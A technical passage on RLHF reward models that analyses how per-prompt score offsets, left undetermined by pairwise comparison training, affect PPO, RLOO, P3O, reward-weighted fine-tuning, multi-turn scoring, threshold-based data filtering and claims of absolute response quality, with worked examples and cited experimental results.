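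The value function can absorb the offsets because it trains on scores that include them. Once it has learned 90 percent of an offset, the $f^2$ term in the variance falls to 1 percent of its former size. The theorem also depends on how the value function is initialized. Adding $f(x)$ to the initial value function gives the same updates as training without the offset, and starting it as a copy of the reward model probably gives it part of the offset from the outset. But the value function also has to predict offsets for prompts it hasn't seen, which it can do only if they follow a pattern, such as a lower offset for longer prompts.

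The unlearned part of the offset can bias response length as well as add noise. PPO usually spreads the final score over the tokens of a response with generalized advantage estimation, which gives a token $k$ steps before the end a share $\lambda^k$ of the difference between the final score and the value function's last prediction. If the value function omits the offset at every token, that token receives an extra $\lambda^k f(x)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the extra signal 20 tokens before the end is 36 percent of what the last token receives. Choices that bring the end closer therefore receive more of the offset. Until the value function learns the offset, training favours shorter responses if the offset is positive and longer ones if it is negative. This bias disappears when $\lambda = 1$.

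Wu and colleagues propose an alternative, P3O, which samples two responses to each prompt and follows the gradient

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}\right].$$

P3O's update is the same as RLOO's with two responses, before P3O corrects for samples from a slightly older policy and limits large updates. The prompt's offset cancels when P3O subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so P3O needs no value function.

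P3O was tested on summaries of Reddit posts with a policy of 6 billion parameters, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts with policies of 1 and 6 billion. On the Anthropic prompts, P3O reached higher rewards than PPO at the same KL divergence, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about offsets, because P3O also treats a whole response as one action and has no value function, and either difference could explain the gain. A direct test would run PPO twice with the same random seed, once with a known constant added to the rewards for each prompt.

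### Fine-tuning with exponential weights

Another way to approach $\pi^*$ avoids policy gradients. The developer samples responses from the reference policy, gives each a weight of $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and fine-tunes the language model to reproduce them in proportion to their weights. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[Z(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big].$$

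The best fit for each prompt is again $\pi^*$, but each prompt is now weighted by $Z(x)$, and an offset $f(x)$ multiplies that weight by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an offset of 2 makes the weight about 55 times as large.

The weights don't matter if the policy can fit each prompt separately, because it then reaches $\pi^*$ on every prompt. A policy that has to compromise between prompts will fit those with low weights less closely. Suppose a small model can't tell A from B well enough to format them differently, and $\pi^*$ uses lists in 80 percent of responses to A and 20 percent of responses to B. With equal weights, the best single rate is 50 percent. Multiplying B's weight by 55 lowers it to 21 percent, and multiplying A's by 55 instead raises it to 79 percent. Under the objective $J$, by contrast, the best compromise is the same whatever the offsets.

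Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. If the offsets follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, 1,000 prompts count as only about 18 equally weighted ones by the usual formula. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the effective sample size further.

With several responses per prompt, the developer can cancel the offset by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that prompt. With only one response per prompt, this would make every weight 1, so the developer must instead subtract an estimate of the prompt's average score before exponentiating. Any error in that estimate adds a new offset. Filtering responses by a score threshold before fine-tuning is a cruder version of the same method, with weights of 0 and 1.

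### Summing scores over several turns

In a conversation, each response changes the prompt for the next one. Suppose the user's first message is $x$, and write $h_t$ for everything that precedes the policy's response at turn $t$, so that $h_1 = x$. A developer who scores each response and adds up the scores trains the policy to maximise

$$\sum_t r(h_t, y_t).$$

Each history has its own offset, so the sum changes by $f(h_1) + f(h_2) + \dots$. The first term is the same for every policy. The later terms depend on the histories the conversation reaches, which the policy's earlier responses help determine.

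For example, a policy in a two-turn conversation might answer prompt A with either a1, which scores 2.0 and leads to history H1, or a2, which scores 1.0 and leads to history H2. The best second response scores 1.0 after either history, so the total is 3.0 for a1 and 2.0 for a2. Adding 4 to the score of every response that follows H2 changes no comparison between responses to the same history, so the new reward model fits the data equally well. But it raises the total for a2 to 6.0, so the best policy now starts with a2, even though a2 is the worse answer to A.

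Subtracting a group mean from the totals doesn't help. With one conversation of each kind in the group, the change moves a1 from 0.5 to −1.5 and a2 from −0.5 to 1.5. The two conversations get different offsets because they share only their first message.

Even a single constant added to every score can distort training if the policy affects how long the conversation lasts. Adding 1 to each score raises the total for a five-turn conversation by 5 and for a two-turn conversation by 2, which favours longer conversations. Averaging over turns removes this effect, but not the one from H2.

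Potential shaping looks similar but never changes which policies are best, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Shaping could also add 4 to the scores after H2, by setting $\Phi(\text{H2}) = -4$. But with no discounting, it would also subtract 4 from the score of a2 when the conversation enters H2, so the total for a2 would stay at 2.0. The comparisons between a1 and a2 rule out this subtraction, because the score of a1 would then exceed that of a2 by 5.0 instead of 1.0. Comparisons within each history therefore allow the addition but not the subtraction that would offset it.

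An offset remains safe if it depends only on the first message. If every conversation has the same number of turns, it can also depend on the turn number.

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) treats each token as a step and shows that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any per-token reward if the two sequences that annotators compare start from the same state and both run to the end. For conversations, annotators would have to compare two whole conversations that begin with the same message. These comparisons connect H1 and H2 and determine how much better it is to reach one than the other.

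Without such data, a developer can sample several responses to each conversation history and subtract their mean score from each response's score. This removes the offsets, but it also removes the credit an early response would earn for making later ones better. Training would then encourage a clarifying question only if the question itself scored well.

### Offsets that depend on the response format

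*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure. Suppose one prompt is a request for an academic paper, another is a request for a short brief, and every training response is in the requested format. A reward model could add a bonus to anything written like an academic paper. This bonus would be the same for every training response to a given prompt, so it wouldn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

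During training, however, the policy may write an academic paper when the user wanted a brief. The bonus then changes the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and subtracting a group mean doesn't remove it. Annotators never compared a paper with a brief under the same prompt, so the two formats form separate components of the comparison graph, each with its own constant.

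The proposed remedy, Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC), attaches an extra linear layer to the last token of the prompt. Its output $C(x)$ estimates the average score of responses to that prompt, and the reward model trains with an additional penalty proportional to

$$\big(r(x,y_c)-C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_l)-C(x)\big)^2,$$

where $y_c$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses. The policy then trains on $r(x,y) - C(x)$. Since the layer reads only the prompt, this subtraction is a pure offset and can't change how two responses to a prompt compare. Any change in their order has to come from the penalty, which equals

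$$2\big(\bar r - C(x)\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

with $\bar r$ as the average of the two scores. The first term pushes prompts towards averages that the layer can predict. The second shrinks the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, which the data do identify. This may be one reason why larger penalties made the reward models less accurate.

For one test, Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats. A standard reward model gave very high scores to technology articles. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, it scored a technology article slightly above an advertisement (−3.01 versus −3.15). The model with PBC scored the advertisement higher (−4.19 versus −5.76). PBC also brought the formats' average scores closer together.

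They then used PPO to train Llama-2-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on each of several reward models, starting the value function from that reward model. The table gives results on four sets of test questions and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of graded conversations. ODIN is an earlier correction for length bias, and LPBC corrects for length and prompt bias jointly.

| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | BBH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
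|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.82 | 29.53 | 31.65 | 36.57 | 3.09 |
| PBC | 43.84 | 31.61 | 30.99 | 38.50 | 2.98 |
| ODIN | 42.29 | 29.82 | 32.01 | 39.43 | 3.12 |
| ODIN with PBC | 45.56 | 32.04 | 31.32 | 40.80 | 3.21 |
| LPBC | 45.94 | 31.57 | 32.04 | 38.75 | 3.67 |

PBC by itself helped on DROP and TruthfulQA, made no difference on MMLU, and did slightly worse on the other two. On a benchmark for reward models, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.7 to 74.0 percent, while its accuracy on safety and reasoning rose by about 3 points each. The combinations with a length correction did better, but they change the reward in several ways at once. None of these comparisons tests subtracting a prompt constant while leaving the reward model otherwise unchanged, so they can't show how much offsets alone disturb PPO. The four question sets also provide little evidence about whether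 a policy writes in the format the user requested.

### Forecasting a policy's response to a new reward model

The theory above predicts which changes to a reward model should alter a policy, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a version of that prediction. Let $\phi(y)$ be a countable feature of a response, such as its number of headers. If a small training step multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$ and renormalises, the mean of the feature changes by approximately

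$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(\phi, r)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ is the covariance over responses to prompt $x$. Replacing the reward model changes this by the covariance of $\phi$ with the change in scores, $\Delta r$. An offset is constant within a prompt and so has zero covariance with any feature.

Computing the covariance over responses pooled across prompts would give the wrong forecast. Suppose a developer replaces the original reward model with the shifted one, and the responses have the lengths used earlier, 300, 250 and 200 words for A and 150, 100 and 50 for B. Within each prompt, $\Delta r$ is constant, so the forecast is no change in length. Over all six responses, the covariance between length and $\Delta r$ is −150, so the forecast would be shorter responses. With RLOO or GRPO, the two models lead to identical updates.

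The researchers retrained a reward model to alter its preferences for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They made eight altered versions and a placebo that kept the old preferences. They then trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on each of the nine reward models, using RLOO for 200 steps per run, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed the forecasts before the first run, using 16 responses to each of 200 prompts.

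Response length ran out of control in two of the eight altered versions, so the main analysis excluded them under a rule fixed in advance. In the other six, the forecast had a consistent sign for 20 feature changes and got the direction of all 20 right. It explained 82 percent of the changes in headers, list markers and length, measured against the placebo. An alternative forecast, based on how much the score drops when one deletes a feature from a response, explained 50 percent. It did especially badly on length, which one can't simply delete.

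The within-prompt forecast also explained 75 percent with GRPO and, without refitting, 66 percent when three models trained on more data replaced the original reward model. These tests changed how the reward models scored features but not their offsets, which RLOO and GRPO remove by construction. The results therefore support the within-prompt theory, but they do not show that PPO or batch-wide scaling would behave as well.

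Forecasts of quality stayed accurate for a shorter time. The researchers measured how far the score from the original reward model exceeded the average score from two stronger ones. None of these runs trained on the original model, so this gap could be compared across all of them. The gap widens when the original model's scores rise without the responses getting better. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six altered reward models by their effect on the gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. Differences in the spread of scores for each prompt may have contributed to this reversal, because RLOO makes larger updates when the spread is larger, and the spread differed by a factor of up to 1.56. But the reversal also appeared when all versions started with the same spread.

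The runs also stopped well short of the KL-regularised optimum. With $\beta = 0.005$, features should eventually move by $1/\beta = 200$ times the covariance, but after 200 steps they had moved by 41 to 49 times. Runs of 400 steps with different values of $\beta$ also levelled off, at a point that depended on $\beta$ less strongly than the formula for $\pi^*$ implies. If training typically ends this far from the optimum, a guarantee about the optimum gives developers limited protection, so they have more reason to choose an algorithm whose individual updates don't depend on the offsets.

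## Thresholds, data selection and claims of absolute quality

Training can cancel the offsets because an algorithm such as RLOO compares only responses to the same prompt. The offsets often do affect dataset filtering, where developers may keep every response above a minimum score or the top 30 percent of all responses. Both rules compare scores across different prompts.

### One bar for every prompt

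A developer who keeps every response scoring at least 1.2 keeps a1 and b1 under the original model. Under the shifted model, the same threshold keeps a1, b1, b2 and b3, so the developer keeps the worst answer to B but discards the second-best answer to A. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because any threshold low enough to keep a1, which scores 2.0, also keeps b3, which scores 3.0.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution. Let $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ be the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores before an offset $f(x)$. With a bar at $b$, the share of responses that pass is

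$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{b - \mu(x) - f(x)}{s(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the bar is one standard deviation above the prompt's mean, 16 percent of responses pass. An offset of one standard deviation raises this to 50 percent, and an offset of two raises it to 84 percent. An offset of minus one lowers it to 2 percent. The answers are the same in all four cases.

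A single threshold applied to a whole dataset therefore filters partly by prompt. Suppose half of the variance in scores lies between prompts and the threshold keeps the top 30 percent of responses. It then keeps 60 percent of the responses to a prompt whose mean score is one standard deviation above the average prompt's, but only 4 percent of the responses to a prompt one standard deviation below. Some of this difference may reflect better answers to some prompts, but within-prompt comparisons don't determine how much.

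The filter can also favour certain kinds of prompt. In the length check described earlier, released scorers gave responses to longer prompts scores up to 0.39 standard deviations lower, while human ratings differed by only 0.05. If both groups had normally distributed scores with the same spread, a threshold that kept 30 percent of responses to shorter prompts would keep 18 percent of responses to longer ones with a gap of 0.39, and 28 percent with a gap of 0.05. Filtering would then unintentionally reduce the share of long prompts in the data.

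### Keeping a fixed share

Pooled selection ranks all $N$ responses on one scale and keeps the top $K$. Unlike a fixed threshold, it keeps the same responses when one constant is added to every score in the dataset, or when all the scores go through the same strictly increasing transformation. Adding a separate constant for each prompt can change which responses it keeps. The top three responses are a1, b1 and a2 under the original model, but b1, b2 and b3 under the shifted one.

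Since offsets never change the order of responses to one prompt, they can only change how many places each prompt receives. Starting from the original model, the outcome depends on the constant added to B's scores:

| Constant added to B | Top three responses |
|---|---|
| Below −1.8 | a1, a2, a3 |
| −1.8 to 0.5 | a1, a2, b1 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | a1, b1, b2 |
| Above 3.0 | b1, b2, b3 |

To find out whether a change in the selection helps, a developer needs some outside measure of quality, such as human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a simple identity for this. If $S$ and $T$ are two selections of size $K$, and $U$ is the mean rating of a selection, then

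$$U(T) - U(S) = \frac{|T \setminus S|}{K}\,\big(\bar u_{T \setminus S} - \bar u_{S \setminus T}\big).$$

The first factor is the share of selected responses that were replaced, and the bracket is the average rating of the replacements minus that of the responses they replaced. In the example, b2 and b3 replace a1 and a2. If raters give both prompts' responses 3, 2 and 1, the change lowers the mean rating by 0.67. If they instead give B's responses 5, 4 and 3, it raises the mean by 0.67. The annotators' within-prompt preferences could be identical in both cases.

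The researchers also measured how much selection could improve if the right number of responses were kept for each prompt. They used each of six reward models to select 454 of the 1,512 responses in HelpSteer's validation set, which human raters had graded for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Changing how many of the 454 came from each prompt, while keeping each model's rankings within prompts, could have raised the mean rating of the selected responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting those rankings afterwards could have added only another 0.035 to 0.055 points.

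These figures overstate how much a developer could gain in practice. The ideal distribution of places uses the ratings themselves, and only one annotator rated each response, so prompts that happened to get lenient raters receive more places. The second figure is also small partly because the ideal distribution already avoids prompts whose best answers the model ranked too low.

Filtering by raw score rather than centered score greatly changes which data a developer keeps. When the researchers selected the top 30 percent of a training pool once by each score, the two selections shared only about 46 percent of their responses. Preference training on either selection produced policies that judges could not tell apart. But the judges often changed their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

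### Reusing a bar on new prompts

A developer might set a threshold on one dataset and apply it to the next. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by choosing a threshold that kept about 30 percent of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts, then applying it to the other half and to HelpSteer2, a later dataset. They did this in both directions, which gives the ranges below. The last two columns show the share of kept responses that human raters graded below 2. These shares come from a second threshold, fitted to limit such responses, which kept the same proportions of responses as the first.

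| Reward model | Trained on | Kept, other half | Kept, HelpSteer2 | Below 2, source half | Below 2, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 26–33% | 46–49% | 0.4–2.2% | 4.0–4.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 30% | 32–33% | 0.9–3.1% | 3.5–3.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | Comparisons | 30–31% | 49–50% | 0.4–2.6% | 6.6–6.7% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 26–35% | 54–57% | 0.4–1.8% | 4.4–4.5% |
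| URM-8B | Ratings | 27–32% | 58–60% | 1.3–2.2% | 3.4–3.8% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 29–34% | 54–57% | 0.4–1.7% | 8.0–8.5% |

Within HelpSteer, the threshold kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. Chance could explain most of this variation, because each half has only about 190 prompts. On HelpSteer2, the threshold kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models.

Comparison training leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the three models trained on ratings shifted most. A higher share isn't necessarily a mistake either, since more responses should pass if HelpSteer2's are better. The mean rating of the kept responses was almost the same on both datasets, at about 3.2 to 3.4. But the share of poor responses rose for every model, and for DPA-Mistral-7B it went from about 1 percent to about 8 percent. The two datasets also differ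 in their raters, their rating procedure and the models that wrote the responses, so the test can't separate a change in quality from a change in the scale.

A developer who needs a fixed amount of data should set a new cut-off for each dataset, but one who needs a fixed level of quality should have people rate a sample of the new responses that score near the cut-off.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) recommends models trained on ratings for filtering by an absolute score, and Bradley-Terry models only for relative filters, such as keeping the best of ten responses to one prompt. Wang and colleagues first trained their own reward model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, then continued training it on comparisons and extrapolated the change in its weights. The final model's scores on a standard benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, so starting from a rating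 scale doesn't keep a model on that scale once it trains on comparisons alone.

### Choosing prompts instead of responses

Developers often filter whole prompts, for example to remove confusing questions or to find questions a policy can still learn from. Only some filtering criteria depend on the offset. The table applies six criteria to the example. The expected gain is how much the better of two random responses outscores a single random response on average.

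| Criterion | A, both models | B, original | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.00 | 0.43 | 4.43 |
| Best score | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Worst score | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Gap between best and worst | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Expected gain from a second response | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Choosing the prompt with the highest mean, best or worst score gives A under the original model and B under the shifted one, whereas choosing by spread, gap or expected gain gives B under both.

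A fixed minimum for spread, gap or expected gain still depends on the unit of the scores, as it does for preference pairs. The problem is more serious if the scale effectively differs between prompts. If a quarter of the annotators judged B's responses at random, annotators as a group would prefer b1 to b3 in 83 percent of comparisons instead of 94, and the Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of 1.6 instead of 2.8. The gap for A would then be wider than the gap for B, although the quality of the answers hadn't changed.

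Spread also can't distinguish prompts that are too easy from prompts that are too hard. When rewards record only whether an answer is correct, a prompt that the policy solves 10 percent of the time has the same spread as one it solves 90 percent of the time. *MM-Eureka* (2025), which trains models to reason about text and images, uses rewards of this kind. It drops prompts for which the sampled responses are all correct or all incorrect, because GRPO gets no training signal when every reward in a group is the same. In an ablation without this filter, accuracy rose at first and later collapsed almost to zero. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt would not affect the filter, but a developer who wanted to drop only the impossible prompts would need to know the level of the rewards.

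### Published recipes

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, combine criteria of both kinds. Their theory is that unclear prompts lead to answers that are poor and inconsistent. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and kept the prompt if it met three conditions:

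- The rejected response scored above the median for rejected responses.
- The rejected response was longer than the median.
- The gap between the two scores was below the median.

Only the condition on the rejected response's score depends on the offset. Its dependence is partial, because

$$r(x,y_l) = \bar r - \tfrac12\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the pair's two scores. A minimum for the rejected score thus favours pairs with a high average, which contains the offset, and pairs with a narrow gap, which doesn't.

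Suppose a developer applied the filter to A and B, keeping a prompt only if it had the higher rejected score, the longer rejected response and the narrower gap. Under the original model, A meets all three conditions. Under the shifted model, B has the higher rejected score, so neither prompt meets all three.

The filter kept 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts. Training on them with DPO gave the policy a length-controlled win rate of 57.8 percent on AlpacaEval2, an automatic test of instruction following, compared with 48.4 percent for training on all the prompts. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the prompts, and it rated 31.6 percent of the unfiltered set as low quality. Filtering only on rejected scores reduced this to 7.9 percent, filtering only on length to 14.5 percent, and filtering only on the score gap to 26.5 percent. Much of the filter's effect therefore probably came from the average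 level of a pair's scores, which within-prompt comparisons leave undetermined.

For that level, Yu and colleagues relied mainly on ArmoRM, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski classify as trained on ratings. Its usual output combines several predicted ratings, and 81 percent of the variance of this combined score on HelpSteer2 lies between prompts, compared with 51 percent for its helpfulness rating alone. Yu and colleagues also got good results with a language-model judge's scores from 0 to 10 and with human ratings. Their results are evidence that a minimum score can work with scorers of these kinds, but don't show that it would work as well with a model trained only on comparisons.

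The paper's later experiments use the same thresholds on other data. The filter kept 23 percent of the prompts in the main experiment but 44 percent when Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the responses. The increase is presumably due partly to better answers and partly to sampling 32 responses instead of 64, since the worst of 32 is usually less bad than the worst of 64. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote new prompts, the filter kept 81 percent of those based on unfiltered examples and 94 percent of those based on filtered ones. Filtering the latter group raised the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 53.6 to 60.2 percent but slightly lowered the scores on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard and WildBench.

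*Magpie* (2024), a method for generating instruction data, offers a minimum reward and a minimum reward difference as alternative filters. The reward difference subtracts the score of a baseline response to the same instruction, which cancels any constant added for that prompt, so it suits a scorer trained on comparisons. The minimum reward needs a scorer whose constant for each prompt is fixed in some other way. *Magpie* describes the minimum reward as a way to remove repetitions and refusals, but a refusal may be the best response to a dangerous request, and a fixed minimum could remove it because the constant for that prompt is low.

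In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the policy on them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that the method has no canonical implementation and names RAFT as one formal version. The developer faces the same choice here, and can rank responses separately for each prompt or all together. If two responses are kept, ranking per prompt selects a1 and b1 under both models. Ranking all six together selects a1 and b1 under the original model but b1 and b2 under the shifted one. Ranking per prompt therefore needs only a scorer trained on comparisons, while global ranking needs scores with a common level across prompts. However, ranking per prompt keeps b1 even if every answer to B is bad.

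A bar that moves with the prompt can avoid this when a better source of responses is available. *RISE-RL* (2026) gives a policy extra guidance on some attempts and scores the results against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. It trains on a guided attempt only if

$$\frac{r^{\text{guided}} - \bar r^{\text{unguided}}}{\sigma^{\text{unguided}} + \epsilon} > 0,$$

where the bar and $\sigma$ denote the mean and standard deviation of the unguided attempts, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Since only the sign matters, neither an offset nor a change of scale affects the choice. Replacing this filter with signed weights for all guided attempts lowered the average of two science benchmarks from 63.1 to 60.4. The experiment didn't include a fixed minimum score, so it doesn't show which kind of bar is better.

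Invariance also doesn't determine which gaps a developer should prefer. Yu and colleagues keep narrow gaps, while *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) keeps the 40 percent of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item. In that paper's ablation, the filtering method made almost no difference when it discarded 20 or 40 percent of the pairs, but performance fell sharply when it discarded the 90 percent with the smallest gaps. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, note that earlier findings on this question contradict each other.

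Developers form the pairs in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 64 responses are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average, while two random responses are only about 1.1 apart. The same gap could therefore be narrow for one dataset and wide for another.

### Claims of absolute quality

People also read scores directly, as statements about how good something is. Each such claim needs a premise that comparisons within prompts don't supply.

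Calling a response good requires a standard outside the set of responses. In an example from the annotation guidelines of Wang and colleagues, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two responses give 8 pm and 10 pm. Both are wrong, since the answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. An annotator forced to choose would still pick a winner, and a reward model would learn to give it the higher score. The guidelines therefore let annotators mark that neither response is valid, but Wang and colleagues excluded these labels from the final preference data.

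Such labels would have helped to determine the offsets. Suppose a response with score $r$ is acceptable with probability $\sigma(r)$, independently of the other response. The probability that an annotator rejects both b2 and b3 is then

$$\big(1-\sigma(0.5)\big)\big(1-\sigma(-1.0)\big) \approx 0.28$$

under the original model and about 0.0005 under the shifted one. A reliable rating of b1 would also help, and it would place b2 and b3 as well, provided the developer knew how many rating points correspond to one point of reward. An error in that one rating would move all three responses together.

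The Bradley-Terry loss gives no meaning to a score of zero, so a positive score doesn't by itself show that a response is acceptable. Adding a penalty that pushes the average score towards zero only makes zero a typical score, and typical responses may be unacceptable or excellent. To use zero as the threshold for acceptability, a developer needs evidence that people begin to accept responses at that score for every kind of prompt on which the threshold will be used. Labels pooled over all prompts aren't enough, because the threshold can be right on average but badly wrong for legal questions or poems.

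The scores implied by DPO have a meaningful zero, but it doesn't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. A score is positive when the trained policy is more likely than the reference policy to give the response. Because each policy's probabilities add to 1, every prompt must have some responses with negative scores unless the two policies are identical on it, even if every possible response is good. In the example with $\beta = 1$, b2 gets a score of −0.49, which means only that training made b2 less likely.

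Claims that some prompts are harder than others often rest on lower average scores. Prompt B looks harder than prompt A under the original model, where its mean is 0.43 against 1.00, but much easier under the shifted model. Inferring difficulty from scores requires score levels that are comparable across prompts and a scorer that responds to difficulty itself, rather than to features that go with it, such as length. Difficulty also depends on the policy, since a question that a small model fails may be routine for a large one. For tasks with checkable answers, the share of correct attempts measures difficulty directly. With comparison data alone, a developer can find prompts on which one policy does much worse than another, which shows where the weaker policy has something to learn but not how hard the prompts are for both.

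A claim that a model has reached a given quality uses its mean reward score as a standard, as when a company decides to release a model once it averages 3. In the example, the policy that always gives the best response would pass only under the shifted reward model. Fixing the prompts and the reward model makes the number repeatable but doesn't give it a meaning. The developer also has to show what an average of 3 corresponds to in human ratings or successful tasks, and to check this again after training, because a policy can learn to raise its scores without improving its answers. The developer doesn't need to show this to claim that the model beats a named older model in 70 percent of comparisons on a stated set of prompts.

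### Scores relative to a reference

Subtracting the score of a reference response replaces an absolute claim with one that comparisons can support. The difference determines how likely annotators are to prefer the response to the reference. If a2 and b2 are the references, this probability is 73 percent for a1 and 79 percent for b1 under both models. A developer who keeps responses with at least a 75 percent chance of being preferred to the reference would keep only b1.

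This doesn't show that b1 is a better answer than a1, because the reference answer to B may be weaker. The result depends on the reference, so a good response can fail the test if its reference is excellent, and a bad one can pass if its reference is worse. To conclude that a response is good in absolute terms, we need an extra premise about the references, for example that an expert has checked each one and found it correct and complete. A response that reliably beats such a reference is good in its own right, if the reward model is accurate when comparing answers of that quality.

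Averaging the scores of several references makes the baseline less noisy, but the result still depends on their source. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered HelpSteer scores on twelve references per prompt, six from each of two small language models. Using only the six from one model changed 9 to 25 percent of the selected responses, while using three from each changed 3 to 6 percent. The mix of models therefore mattered more than the number of references. In the same experiments, centering lowered the average human rating of the responses that pooled selection kept, so a valid relative score isn't necessarily the best one for choosing data.

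Percentiles within a prompt also measure relative standing and, like the ranks in the stopping rule by Jacobson and colleagues, don't depend on the offset. Percentiles among responses to all prompts do depend on it, because using them is a form of pooled selection. Keeping every response above its prompt's 90th percentile selects the top tenth of responses to every prompt, including prompts that the policy never answers well.

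A response's percentile also depends on the policy used for comparison. If scores are normally distributed, a response at the 90th percentile for one policy is at the 61st for a policy with the same spread and an average one standard deviation higher, and at the 24th if the average is two standard deviations higher.

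## What the offsets of trained reward models contain

Subtracting a reference score, or ranking responses within a prompt, removes the offset by discarding the overall level of the prompt's scores. This loses information if the level reflects how good the answers are, but not if it is noise. Only experiments can show which is true of trained reward models.

### What a prompt's average score mixes together

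Suppose responses to different prompts have a real quality $q(x,y)$ on one common scale. Write the score as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + f(x) + e(x,y),$$

where $f(x)$ is the offset and $e(x,y)$ is the error on individual responses, which averages to zero within each prompt. The prompt's average score is then

$$\bar r(x) = \bar q(x) + f(x).$$

Prompt B's average score of 4.43 under the shifted model could come from answers with an average quality of 0.43 and an offset of 4, or from answers with an average quality of 4.43 and no offset. Scoring more responses to B would make the average more precise but would not separate quality from offset.

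Giving every prompt the same reply doesn't isolate the offset either, because a fixed reply suits some prompts better than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave every HelpSteer2 prompt the same polite but empty reply. Across prompts, the correlation between this reply's score and the average score of the real responses ranged from −0.30 to 0.40 for six reward models. If both scores consisted mostly of a constant that each prompt adds to all possible replies, the correlations would be close to 1. Much of a prompt's average score therefore seems to depend on the kind of response people or models usually write for it.

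Centering subtracts both $\bar q(x)$ and $f(x)$, so it can raise or lower the average rating of the responses a developer keeps. Suppose the developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the six responses in the example. These are b1 and b2 under the shifted model's raw scores, and b1 and a1 under centered scores. If raters give each prompt's responses 3, 2 and 1, centering raises the average rating of the kept responses from 2.5 to 3.0. If they instead give B's responses 5, 4 and 3 and leave A's unchanged, centering lowers the average from 4.5 to 4.0.

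### How much scores vary between prompts

On HelpSteer2, between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts, compared with −1 percent for human helpfulness ratings. The estimator corrects for sampling noise, so it can fall slightly below zero. On HelpSteer, the shares were 45 to 65 percent for eighteen released scorers and 26 percent for human ratings. At face value, model scores reflect differences between prompts that human ratings don't.

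Some of the gap comes from noise in HelpSteer's single ratings, which adds variance within prompts and so lowers the human share. Correcting for this noise raises that share to between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable one assumes the annotators were. The upper part of that range overlaps the scorers' shares.

Noise can't explain the result on HelpSteer2, because each rating there combines several annotators' ratings. The annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and may have judged each response partly against the other. That could explain why the two helpfulness ratings have a correlation of −0.08 in the training data. The ratings would then omit real differences between prompts, and even a scorer with perfect offsets would show a higher share. The other differences between the two datasets noted earlier may also matter.

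When every response was scored again with one generic instruction in place of its prompt, the prompt's own text could no longer affect the score. Differences between the original prompts' average scores still accounted for 47 to 79 percent of the variance on HelpSteer, depending on which of the six models did the scoring. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and often a length, and these features are apparently enough to separate one prompt's scores from another's.

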